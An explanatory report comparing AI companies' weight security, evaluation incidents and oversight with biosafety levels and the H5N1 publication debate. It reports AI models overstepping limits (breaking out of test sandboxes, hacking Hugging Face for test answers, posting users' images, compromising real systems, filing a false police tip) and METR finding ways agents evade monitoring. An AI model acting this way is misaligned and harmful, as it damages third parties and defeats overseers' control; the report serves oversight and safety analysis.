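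Anthropic considered its Mythos model too good at finding security flaws for a general release. In April 2026 it let about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, use the model on Anthropic's terms to improve their own defences, without giving them copies. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online chat group reportedly gained access to it too.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report. One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had some legitimate access. The group then guessed where to find Mythos, with help from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. Bloomberg reported that the group had used Mythos ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report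 of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It is unclear what the investigation found.

Bloomberg's report describes people using the model, not copying its weights, although the headline uses the word "leaked". If the report is right, Anthropic could end the problem by closing the route the group had used, which Meta could not do with LLaMA once people had copied its weights. Anthropic withdrew access in another case, after the White House objected that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had done so without needing a threat of export controls (*They screwed us*, 2026).

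David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak of Mythos was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 organisations probably had access. Small risks add up across people just as they do across laboratories. If each of 2,000 people independently had a one in 1,000 chance of passing the access on, the chance that at least one did so would be 86%. With 50 people it would be 5%. The one in 1,000 figure is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real risk, and people at different organisations are not equally trustworthy. But a company can control how many people have access much more easily than how trustworthy they are. Lindner also said that China must already have obtained Mythos, but the only evidence he offered was the group's success.

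### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, companies test whether it can break into computers. To find out how much it can do, they often switch off the safeguards that would stop customers from using it this way. The test environment must then contain the model's actions, much as a laboratory's outer walls must contain a pathogen when an animal is too big for a safety cabinet.

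In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, in an environment with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get online. They worked out that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, broke into its systems, and took answers from its database.

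Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the commentator Dubach (2026). The models reached internal passwords or keys, a database and five customer datasets that seemed related to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that the models had altered any software it sent to customers.

Accounts of who noticed the activity differ slightly. OpenAI says its security team discovered it internally. Hugging Face's staff also detected it, stopped it, and announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that Hugging Face's staff suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated. OpenAI publicly identified its models as responsible on 21 July. Perrigo (2026) writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's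 employees had been unaware of the activity for several days.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. A monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, twelve days before the first recorded action at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This fits research on high-reliability organisations, but it is still unclear how much the alert stood out at the time, since a company that runs many hacking tests presumably gets many alerts about hacking.

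OpenAI shut down the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, but Hugging Face's data had already left its servers. The company's account describes actions over the internet and does not indicate that the models copied their own weights.

The later review turned up more cases. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The agents had taken the images from OpenAI's training data, which included material from users who had not opted out. The links were not publicly listed. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that hosting companies had removed most of the images but some were still online.

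OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations that may have been affected by its models. In *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, Oreskovic (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the difficulty of understanding "petabytes of agent activity logs". These logs are far more complete than any record a laboratory has after a needle accident, but they contain too much for people to read.

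OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models using misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve difficult tasks. Unlike Ebola virus, which does not search for a hole in a laboratory glove, the models spent a great deal of computing power looking for a way online.

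### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's incidents in 2026 were closer to ordinary laboratory accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found them after OpenAI's announcement, when it searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet.

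In these tests, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic's instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. When Claude came across real systems, it mostly treated them as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, it took passwords or keys and got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, it published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

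This was a mistake in James Reason's sense. Anthropic's staff believed the network was sealed, much as the CDC scientist believed the anthrax was dead, so they saw no reason to take other precautions. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, could have revealed the problem sooner.

Unlike anthrax, Claude could notice the mistake, which limits the comparison. The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but warns that three incidents can't establish a trend.

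Anthropic found these incidents on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. The company reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while preparing records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some test runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incident as serious.

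The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a related problem when it tested Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

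Nine in 43 is 21%, whereas the three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. These rates don't show that the British tests were thousands of times more dangerous, because the institute counted any action outside the test's scope, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. Many of Anthropic's runs probably also had no working connection, or gave Claude no reason to use one. Comparing accident rates is of little use unless they count the same events and we know how many chances there were for one to happen.

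### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

In October 2026 Anthropic reported further incidents, which it considered much less severe. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required payment or a token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies.

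Anthropic did not name the organisations, but one case became public. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The Business Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and tell the police. The tip had been marked as spam, so it apparently did no harm. If a detective had followed it up, Anthropic could have withdrawn the tip, but the detective's time would still have been lost.

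Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. That is plausible for the cases it found, although the company is judging its own accidents. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a stronger control than instructing the model to avoid harmful actions, because a model with no connection can't submit a form, however it interprets its task. The Hugging Face incident shows that such a barrier can still fail if a capable model finds a flaw in it.

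### No known leak of a leading closed model

No company has publicly reported accidentally releasing the weights of a leading closed model, such as the most capable versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini, and no such weights are known to be circulating. In October 2022, a break-in at NovelAI, a smaller company, led to copies of its closed image-generating model spreading online, but those weights were stolen rather than released by accident.

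There are good reasons why the mistakes behind the Claude Code leak have not released weights. Claude Code runs on customers' computers, so Anthropic has to send them each new version. Customers never receive Claude's weights, and staff have no routine reason to package them for the public. Weight files are also much harder to overlook because of their size. At 40 characters a line, 512,000 lines of code take up about 20 megabytes, and a two-terabyte weight file would be about 100,000 times as large.

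But the lack of a known leak is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, even though it had a record of everything the model did. Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential files about the company's AI computers to a personal account in May 2022, and Google did not detect the copying until December 2023.

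Even a company that notices a breach may not disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models, so this was not a weight leak. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public did not learn of the break-in until the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

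Whoever has the weights may keep quiet too. The public learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because someone posted the files for everyone to use. A government or criminal group that found an unprotected copy would have good reason to keep it secret.

A short calculation shows how much the silence is worth. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a probability p that a leak has happened, and that a leak would have become public by now with probability d. After hearing of no leak, that person should lower the probability to

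p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 10% and nine in ten leaks would become public, the probability falls to about 1%. If only one in ten would, it falls to about 9%. The silence is therefore fairly strong evidence that nobody has posted a leading model's weights on a public site, where users would probably recognise the model within days, as they did with Mistral's. It is very weak evidence that no careful group has kept a copy to itself.

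Even a complete record would be short. Five companies that had guarded such weights for four years each would have 20 company-years of experience between them. If each company had a 14% chance of a leak every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no leaks in that time.

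## How do security levels for model weights compare with biosafety levels?

The public record of leaks is too short to show how well AI companies protect their weights, so it is better to look at the protections themselves. Two numbered scales describe them. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade a developer by the attackers it could withstand. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL), which are based on the biosafety levels, match precautions to what a model can do. On both scales, as in biosafety, each level adds precautions to those of the level below. But both scales deal mainly with theft, and companies apply them to themselves.

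### How RAND drew up its levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. The researchers listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used most of these methods against other targets. One method needs only a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider control of a computer.

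Next, the researchers sorted attackers into five grades and asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each grade was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They used the scores to help decide which security level each precaution belonged to. If a method scored 1 for amateurs and opportunists but higher for organised criminals, the defence against it was introduced at SL3.

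| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added precautions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step login; a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; tracking of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by more than one person |
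| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A network with no connection to the outside world |

The scores are informed guesses. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and the researchers used judgement to combine their answers. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but much less about bribery, break-ins and tampering by suppliers. The count of methods that probably only states could use also varies, from eight in one chapter to about a dozen in the summary.

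The experts also disagreed about the top of the scale. RAND reports that some thought SL3 would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offers the levels as suggestions, not as a standard.

The higher levels rely heavily on redundancy. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all of them failing at once would be 1 in 100 at SL3, 1 in 10,000 at SL4 and 1 in 100 million at SL5. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, and Ron Fouchier made the same assumption about his laboratory's precautions against bird flu. The SL5 figure would not hold if one administrator could switch off all eight layers.

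RAND's list covers theft, so it includes accidents only when a thief could exploit them. Three of the 38 methods depend on someone's mistake: a misconfigured system, a forgotten copy in a less secure place, and a password or key left where others can find it. The xAI developer who published a key on GitHub made the third mistake.

Nevo and colleagues considered eight steps urgent. They wanted companies to write a security plan that covers the theft of weights, keep all copies on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and make it harder to extract them through the software that uses them. The other steps were to watch for disloyal insiders, build overlapping defences, hire outsiders to attack the company's systems, and adopt "confidential computing", in which special chips protect the weights even while the model is running. The researchers thought companies could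 do most of this within about a year. Experts disagreed about how many people should have access, with some insisting on a few dozen at most and others seeing no need to go that low.

### Where companies stand on RAND's scale

In 2024, leading companies had not fully carried out the eight steps, and RAND considered SL5 not yet possible. Its researchers estimated that some of the necessary technology might take five years to develop.

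Others have since tried to speed up progress toward SL5, the top security level. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it and warns that AI models will make weaker attackers more capable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND extends its method from weights to the know-how behind them. The report lists 44 methods of attack and proposes five further levels, but a company can't keep know-how in one guarded place as it can weights.

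Companies do not publish which security level they meet, so outside estimates are rough. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. Any company that allows this with a leading model falls short of SL2, whatever it has spent on its other defences.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and described them as loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help.

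The policy separated the risks of releasing a model from the risks of having one. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous if a thief can get it, even if the company never releases it. Anthropic therefore promised to have its containment measures ready before it trained such a model, and to pause training if the model became too capable for them. This is similar to biosafety practice, which requires a laboratory to be ready before the virus arrives.

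Anthropic also pointed out that BSL-4 rules cover viruses that already exist, while the higher ASLs would cover systems that nobody had built. The company left ASL-4 undefined and promised to decide how to test for it before training an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, out of concern that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 and applied it as a precaution. Biosafety specialists do much the same with an unfamiliar pathogen.

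The change added more than 100 security controls. According to Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. Other controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights and stop company computers from running unapproved programs. Security work occupied 5.2% of the staff, just above the bottom of the 5% to 10% range anticipated in the standard.

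Anthropic's ASL-3 standard should stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees from stealing model weights. It does not cover state hackers who target Anthropic specifically. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the standard came into use, Anthropic also excluded theft by employees who have access to the systems that process weights or can request that access. RAND's SL3 does cover disloyal employees, so ASL-3 is weaker in this respect, although both levels are numbered 3.

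Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that the danger it had in mind required many people to get an unguarded model, which a trick that defeated the model's refusals was more likely to cause than a theft. But an insider who posted the weights online, as somebody did with LLaMA's, would give them to many people at once. The employees whom the standard leaves out are also those most likely to release weights by accident, because they have access to them. The rule on second approvals still applies to these employees.

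A company may also list a precaution that is not running. ASL-3 included filters to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026.

### The policy now in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the term ASL only for existing precautions. It no longer lists controls in advance for more capable models, because Anthropic found that approach too rigid. Instead, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety.

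Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or improve on them. The policy also describes two more dangerous kinds of model: one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and one that could automate AI research. For both, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have security roughly in line with SL4, but it does not promise to reach that level by itself.

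Anthropic's later policy takes more account of competitors than its first version did, on the grounds that if one careful company stopped to improve its protections while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The first version, from 2023, allowed a model's level to fall if the world's defences improved, but not because another company had released something equally dangerous.

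The newer argument has some force, since stealing a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is free to download. It is weakest for whichever company is ahead, because a thief can't get the same abilities elsewhere. The policy allows for this, but only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and such evidence will seldom be easy to get.

Two other leading companies use similar rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability in biology, hacking or improving AI needs safeguards before release, including stronger security, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. OpenAI's leaders make the decision after an internal group advises them, and they may relax the requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. The September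 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers directly to RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for a model that could seriously help someone build a weapon of mass destruction and roughly SL4 for one that could automate the work of the company's AI researchers.

### The scales side by side

| | Biosafety levels | RAND's security levels | Anthropic's current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
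| What sets the level | The pathogen and the procedure | The attacker to withstand | The model's abilities |
| Fixed before work begins? | Yes, for known pathogens | The developer chooses | Partly |
| Who inspects? | Federal inspectors, for select agents | Nobody | The company, with some outside reviewers |
| Who can stop the work? | The laboratory or the government | The developer | Mainly the company's leaders |
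| Main concern | Accidents | Theft | Misuse, theft and harmful actions by models |

A virologist knows roughly what Ebola virus can do before a sample arrives, but an AI company can't fully test a model until it has been trained. If the tests show that the model needs SL4, its weights may already be on servers secured only against criminal gangs. The company can reduce this problem by testing the model during training and extrapolating from smaller models.

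Biologists face the same difficulty with experiments that change a pathogen. Fouchier could not be sure that his modified bird flu would spread between ferrets until he tested it. The sensible rule for such experiments is to prepare for the worst plausible result, and an AI company could likewise secure its next model for the abilities it might have.

The two systems differ more in how they are inspected. An American laboratory that keeps Ebola virus must register with the government and let federal inspectors in. No inspector has a comparable right to check how an AI company stores its weights. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. It must have outside experts review a risk report only if a model could automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. Its trustees can also request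 a review. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and they can be fined for breaking it, but they write the framework themselves.

Biosafety levels and security levels for model weights differ most in who can stop the work. In July 2019, CDC ordered USAMRIID, an Army laboratory that studies Ebola, to halt its research on select agents, partly because of problems with its waste water decontamination. The institute could not decide for itself that the problem was tolerable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the decision rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

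A company can pause its own releases. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay is for six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), and Anthropic may extend it in January.

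Delaying a release gives the company time to build defences, but it does not remove the weights from its servers. A thief might prefer a model that nobody outside the company has prepared for. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, describes how the original 2023 policy also included a promise to pause training, which addressed this problem. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe, and when every competitor with such a model has good protections and Anthropic's are worse. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

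Some precautions work against both accidents and attackers, which makes the difference between them less important. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* gives two examples from biology. Keeping track of dangerous materials makes theft harder and means that fewer untrained people handle them, while near-miss reports can expose work that broke the rules.

AI companies also have to guard against the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that could block harmful actions by the company's own models. An AI agent working inside a company can mishandle a weight file by mistake, as an employee might, or copy it on purpose, as a thief would.

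### Which controls would stop a slip?

Applied to weights, the hierarchy of controls gives this order, strongest first:

| Control | Type | Against a slip | Against a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of training | Reduces the hazard | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
| Fewer copies | Removes part of the hazard | Strong | Strong |
| Encrypted storage | Built-in safeguard | Strong, unless the key gets out too | Fails if the thief gets the key |
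| Limits on outgoing data | Built-in safeguard | Strong for large files | Fairly strong |
| Two-person approval | Rule | Depends on what the second person checks | Stops someone acting alone |
| Decoy files | Detection | None | Can expose an intruder |
| Staff training | Training | Weak | Helps against deceptive emails |

Leaving dangerous material out of training is the only control here that still works after the weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

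So the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next. Hacking may be an especially hard case, since a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what an attacker needs. Removing detailed knowledge of a pathogen might work better. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and anyone who has them can train the missing material back in. The method reduced the model's ability modestly, but no other control in the table could have had any effect on Kimi once its weights were public.

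Keeping fewer copies of sensitive data helps protect it against nearly every threat. Microsoft could have protected its employees' backups more reliably by keeping them out of the shared storage account than by taking more care with the link. Limiting copies also helps protect model weights, although a company that serves millions of customers needs copies in many data centres.

Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the weights. The time needed to send a file is

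time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

Cutting the transfer speed from one gigabit per second to a hundredth of that raises the time needed to copy a 2-terabyte file from four and a half hours to 18 and a half days, which gives the security team a good chance to notice. A thief who first rounds the weights to half a byte each needs only about four and a half days at the slower speed. These speeds are illustrative because Anthropic has not published its limits, and in 2025 it described its controls as preliminary.

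This kind of limit applies equally to accidents and theft. If an engineer had packaged weights by accident, as somebody at Anthropic packaged the source map for Claude Code, the limit would have blocked the transfer because it was far too large. The limit fails if someone has already put a copy outside the restricted area, or carries one out on a drive.

A limit on outgoing data is hard to set for a company that sells access to its model. A service that sends out a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, at about four bytes each, transmits 4 terabytes, which is twice the size of a 2-terabyte set of weights. The company therefore can't only cap its total traffic. It needs a separate limit for each route out of the machines that hold the weights.

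Two-person approval protects better against theft than against mistakes. As Anthropic describes its system, the second person approves a request for access. An employee who wanted to steal the weights would have to persuade a colleague, which is a serious obstacle. But an honest employee with a good reason gets approval and can then copy the file to the wrong place by mistake. To catch that, the second person would have to check the action itself, such as where the file is being copied. Even then, people who approve dozens of sound requests a week may stop reading them closely.

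Security teams plant decoy files that look valuable and raise an alarm when someone opens them. These work only against thieves, because a person about to publish the wrong folder by mistake has no reason to go looking for secrets. Blocking unapproved programs also does little to prevent such mistakes, because people usually make them with approved programs.

Training is the lowest priority because trained people still make serious mistakes. RAND's SL2 includes teaching employees about errors in settings, which is worth an afternoon of their time, but the CDC scientist who sent out live anthrax had been trained for BSL-3 work.

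### Could AI companies use the biosafety manual?

One proposal would create an AI equivalent of the American biosafety manual. A government office would gather specialists to write it, as CDC and NIH gathered more than 200 contributors for theirs. It would summarise the dangers of individual models, as the biosafety manual does for pathogens. Companies would follow the biosafety manual's steps for assessing risk: identify the model's hazards, identify the procedure's hazards, choose a level, consult an outsider, check that the staff are competent, and keep the assessment under review.

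The most obvious objection is that AI engineers have less personal reason to follow a safety manual, since an engineer who ignores it will probably be fine, while a virologist who ignores the biosafety manual may die. The biosafety manual is advisory, and a version for AI might need the force of law to have the same effect. But personal danger did not keep Dugway's staff careful, so legal requirements may matter for laboratories too.

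The speed of AI development is a harder problem. The last two editions of the biosafety manual came out more than ten years apart, while Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. A printed entry on a leading model would be out of date within months. The manual's entries on pathogens also draw on decades of recorded infections, and a new model has no such history. Some of the manual's criteria also fit models poorly. A model's ability to copy itself could stand in for infectivity, but people did the copying in every known leak of weights.

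These objections apply least to the steps for assessing risk, because those steps don't require anyone to know in advance which models will exist. Risk assessment in WHO's manual already starts from the procedure, and the same model can need very different precautions for different procedures, such as answering customers' questions with the safeguards on or running a hacking test with them off.

The second step would have been useful before the hacking tests in which Claude reached real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that accident to a misconfiguration. Anyone who listed the hazards of those tests would have had to ask what would happen if the network was not sealed. But a written assessment does not guarantee that anyone will ask that question. CDC helps to publish the biosafety manual, yet its own laboratory in Atlanta sent out anthrax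 without an approved plan.

### Outside evaluators as inspectors

Some companies have begun to let outsiders observe their work internally. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the evaluator METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

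OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Resident evaluators could avoid the weakness of the announced inspections at Dugway, because a laboratory can tidy up for a visit much more easily than it can keep up appearances for someone who is there every week. But residents may grow used to local habits, as the engineers Diane Vaughan studied did with damaged seals, so an occasional visit from an outsider would still be useful.

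Early results suggest that reviewers' access matters. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reports that one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, an important kind of training, when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such training for its most capable models. In a separate review that October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but thought that material withheld from the public showed weaker monitoring than the published evidence suggested.

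Both reviews concern what models might do and how companies watch them. A group that is good at testing models may not have the skills to check who can copy a weight file or whether a storage system has the right settings. A closer counterpart to a BSL-4 inspection would add security specialists with permission to try to remove a dummy weight file.

The evaluators also lack an inspector's authority. Federal inspectors do not need a laboratory's invitation, and the government can suspend the laboratory's work if they find serious faults. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic or OpenAI can decide how to respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes writing embedded evaluators into American law, along with required risk assessments, testing and audits. He says a White House accord on advanced AI has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Unless such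 a law passes, a company that dislikes its evaluators' conclusions may be able to end the arrangement.

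## Can a dangerous research result be contained once people know it?

Most controls on model weights work because a weight file is large and sits on machines the company can list. A finding that fits in 200 characters is about a ten-billionth the size of a 2-terabyte weight file, so no limit on outgoing data would catch it.

Nobody can memorise a trillion model weights, but a researcher can remember a dangerous result and take it home, much as an infected laboratory worker can take home a virus. The Fort Detrick virologist could leave isolation after 21 days, but isolating a researcher would not make them forget the result. Dismissed researchers also keep what they know. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information, though they dispute its account.

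### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

Some of these hazards lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Others lie in a general idea, from which a capable person can work out the details. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done, as other governments knew after 1945 that an atomic bomb could be built. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to consider, and a warning about the worst of them shortens the search.

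The trick of asking the restaurant chatbot in rhyme is an idea hazard, and a company can control ideas much less easily than data. Attention hazards are a particular problem for safety teams, because attackers can use a published list of the weaknesses that most worry a team to choose their targets.

Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. His paper catalogues possible harms without estimating how common they are, and it doesn't argue for secrecy in general. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing. Another is to put less effort into discovering certain things. In the hierarchy of controls, this counts as removing the hazard, because there is no result to keep secret.

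His discussion of military research could also apply to AI companies. If a country can't keep its secrets once it is about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals, inventing faster does not lengthen its lead, and everyone gets more destructive weapons sooner. A leading AI company whose methods reach its competitors within a year may be in the same position.

### The bird flu papers

Ron Fouchier's work on H5N1 bird flu, which set off the debate about accident rates, also led to the best-known attempt to withhold a biological result. NIH had paid for his experiments in Rotterdam and for similar ones by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both viruses spread through the air between ferrets, but Kawaoka's was a hybrid of H5N1 and a less dangerous flu virus. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Fouchier's paper suggested that it might need only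 a few mutations to do so, according to Science News' *Second of two blocked flu papers released*.

Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. A month later, eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, received both manuscripts by courier with instructions to destroy them after review. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the board then deliberated for more than five weeks. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked the idea of censoring papers but decided the work was too easy to repeat.

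On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never asked for such a restriction before, and in 2005 it had cleared two papers on recreating the 1918 flu virus. The government accepted the advice but could only ask the authors and journals to follow it. In its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), NIH also promised a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the missing details.

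The government could not work out how to provide one. NIH's director told the board that export controls and freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to do so quickly. Withholding the details also threatened a new international agreement on sharing flu samples, because officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, thought they would be shut out. When the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, its only practical choices were full publication or no publication.

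By then the board had also learned that the viruses were not necessarily lethal to ferrets. Fouchier and Kawaoka had explained this at a closed WHO meeting that February, the same month that *A Plea for Caution* described Fouchier's virus as highly efficient at killing infected ferrets. Fouchier's full paper later reported that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died, according to Live Science's *Pandemic Potential?*.

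NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought neither paper would soon enable anyone to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. They expected the findings to help health agencies watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be misused almost at once and doubted that surveillance was fast enough to make use of its findings. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

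The reversal is weak evidence that the board's first decision was wrong. The board changed its advice partly because the viruses turned out to be less deadly than many people had believed, but also because nobody had built a system for sharing the details selectively. Its acting chair, Paul Keim, said he and several colleagues would still have preferred such a system. David Relman, who voted against Fouchier's paper, had seen no new data that reassured him. NIH also ran the board, had paid for the experiments and funded many of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that the possible consequences of voting against NIH's interests had crossed his mind, but said he had voted according to his conscience.

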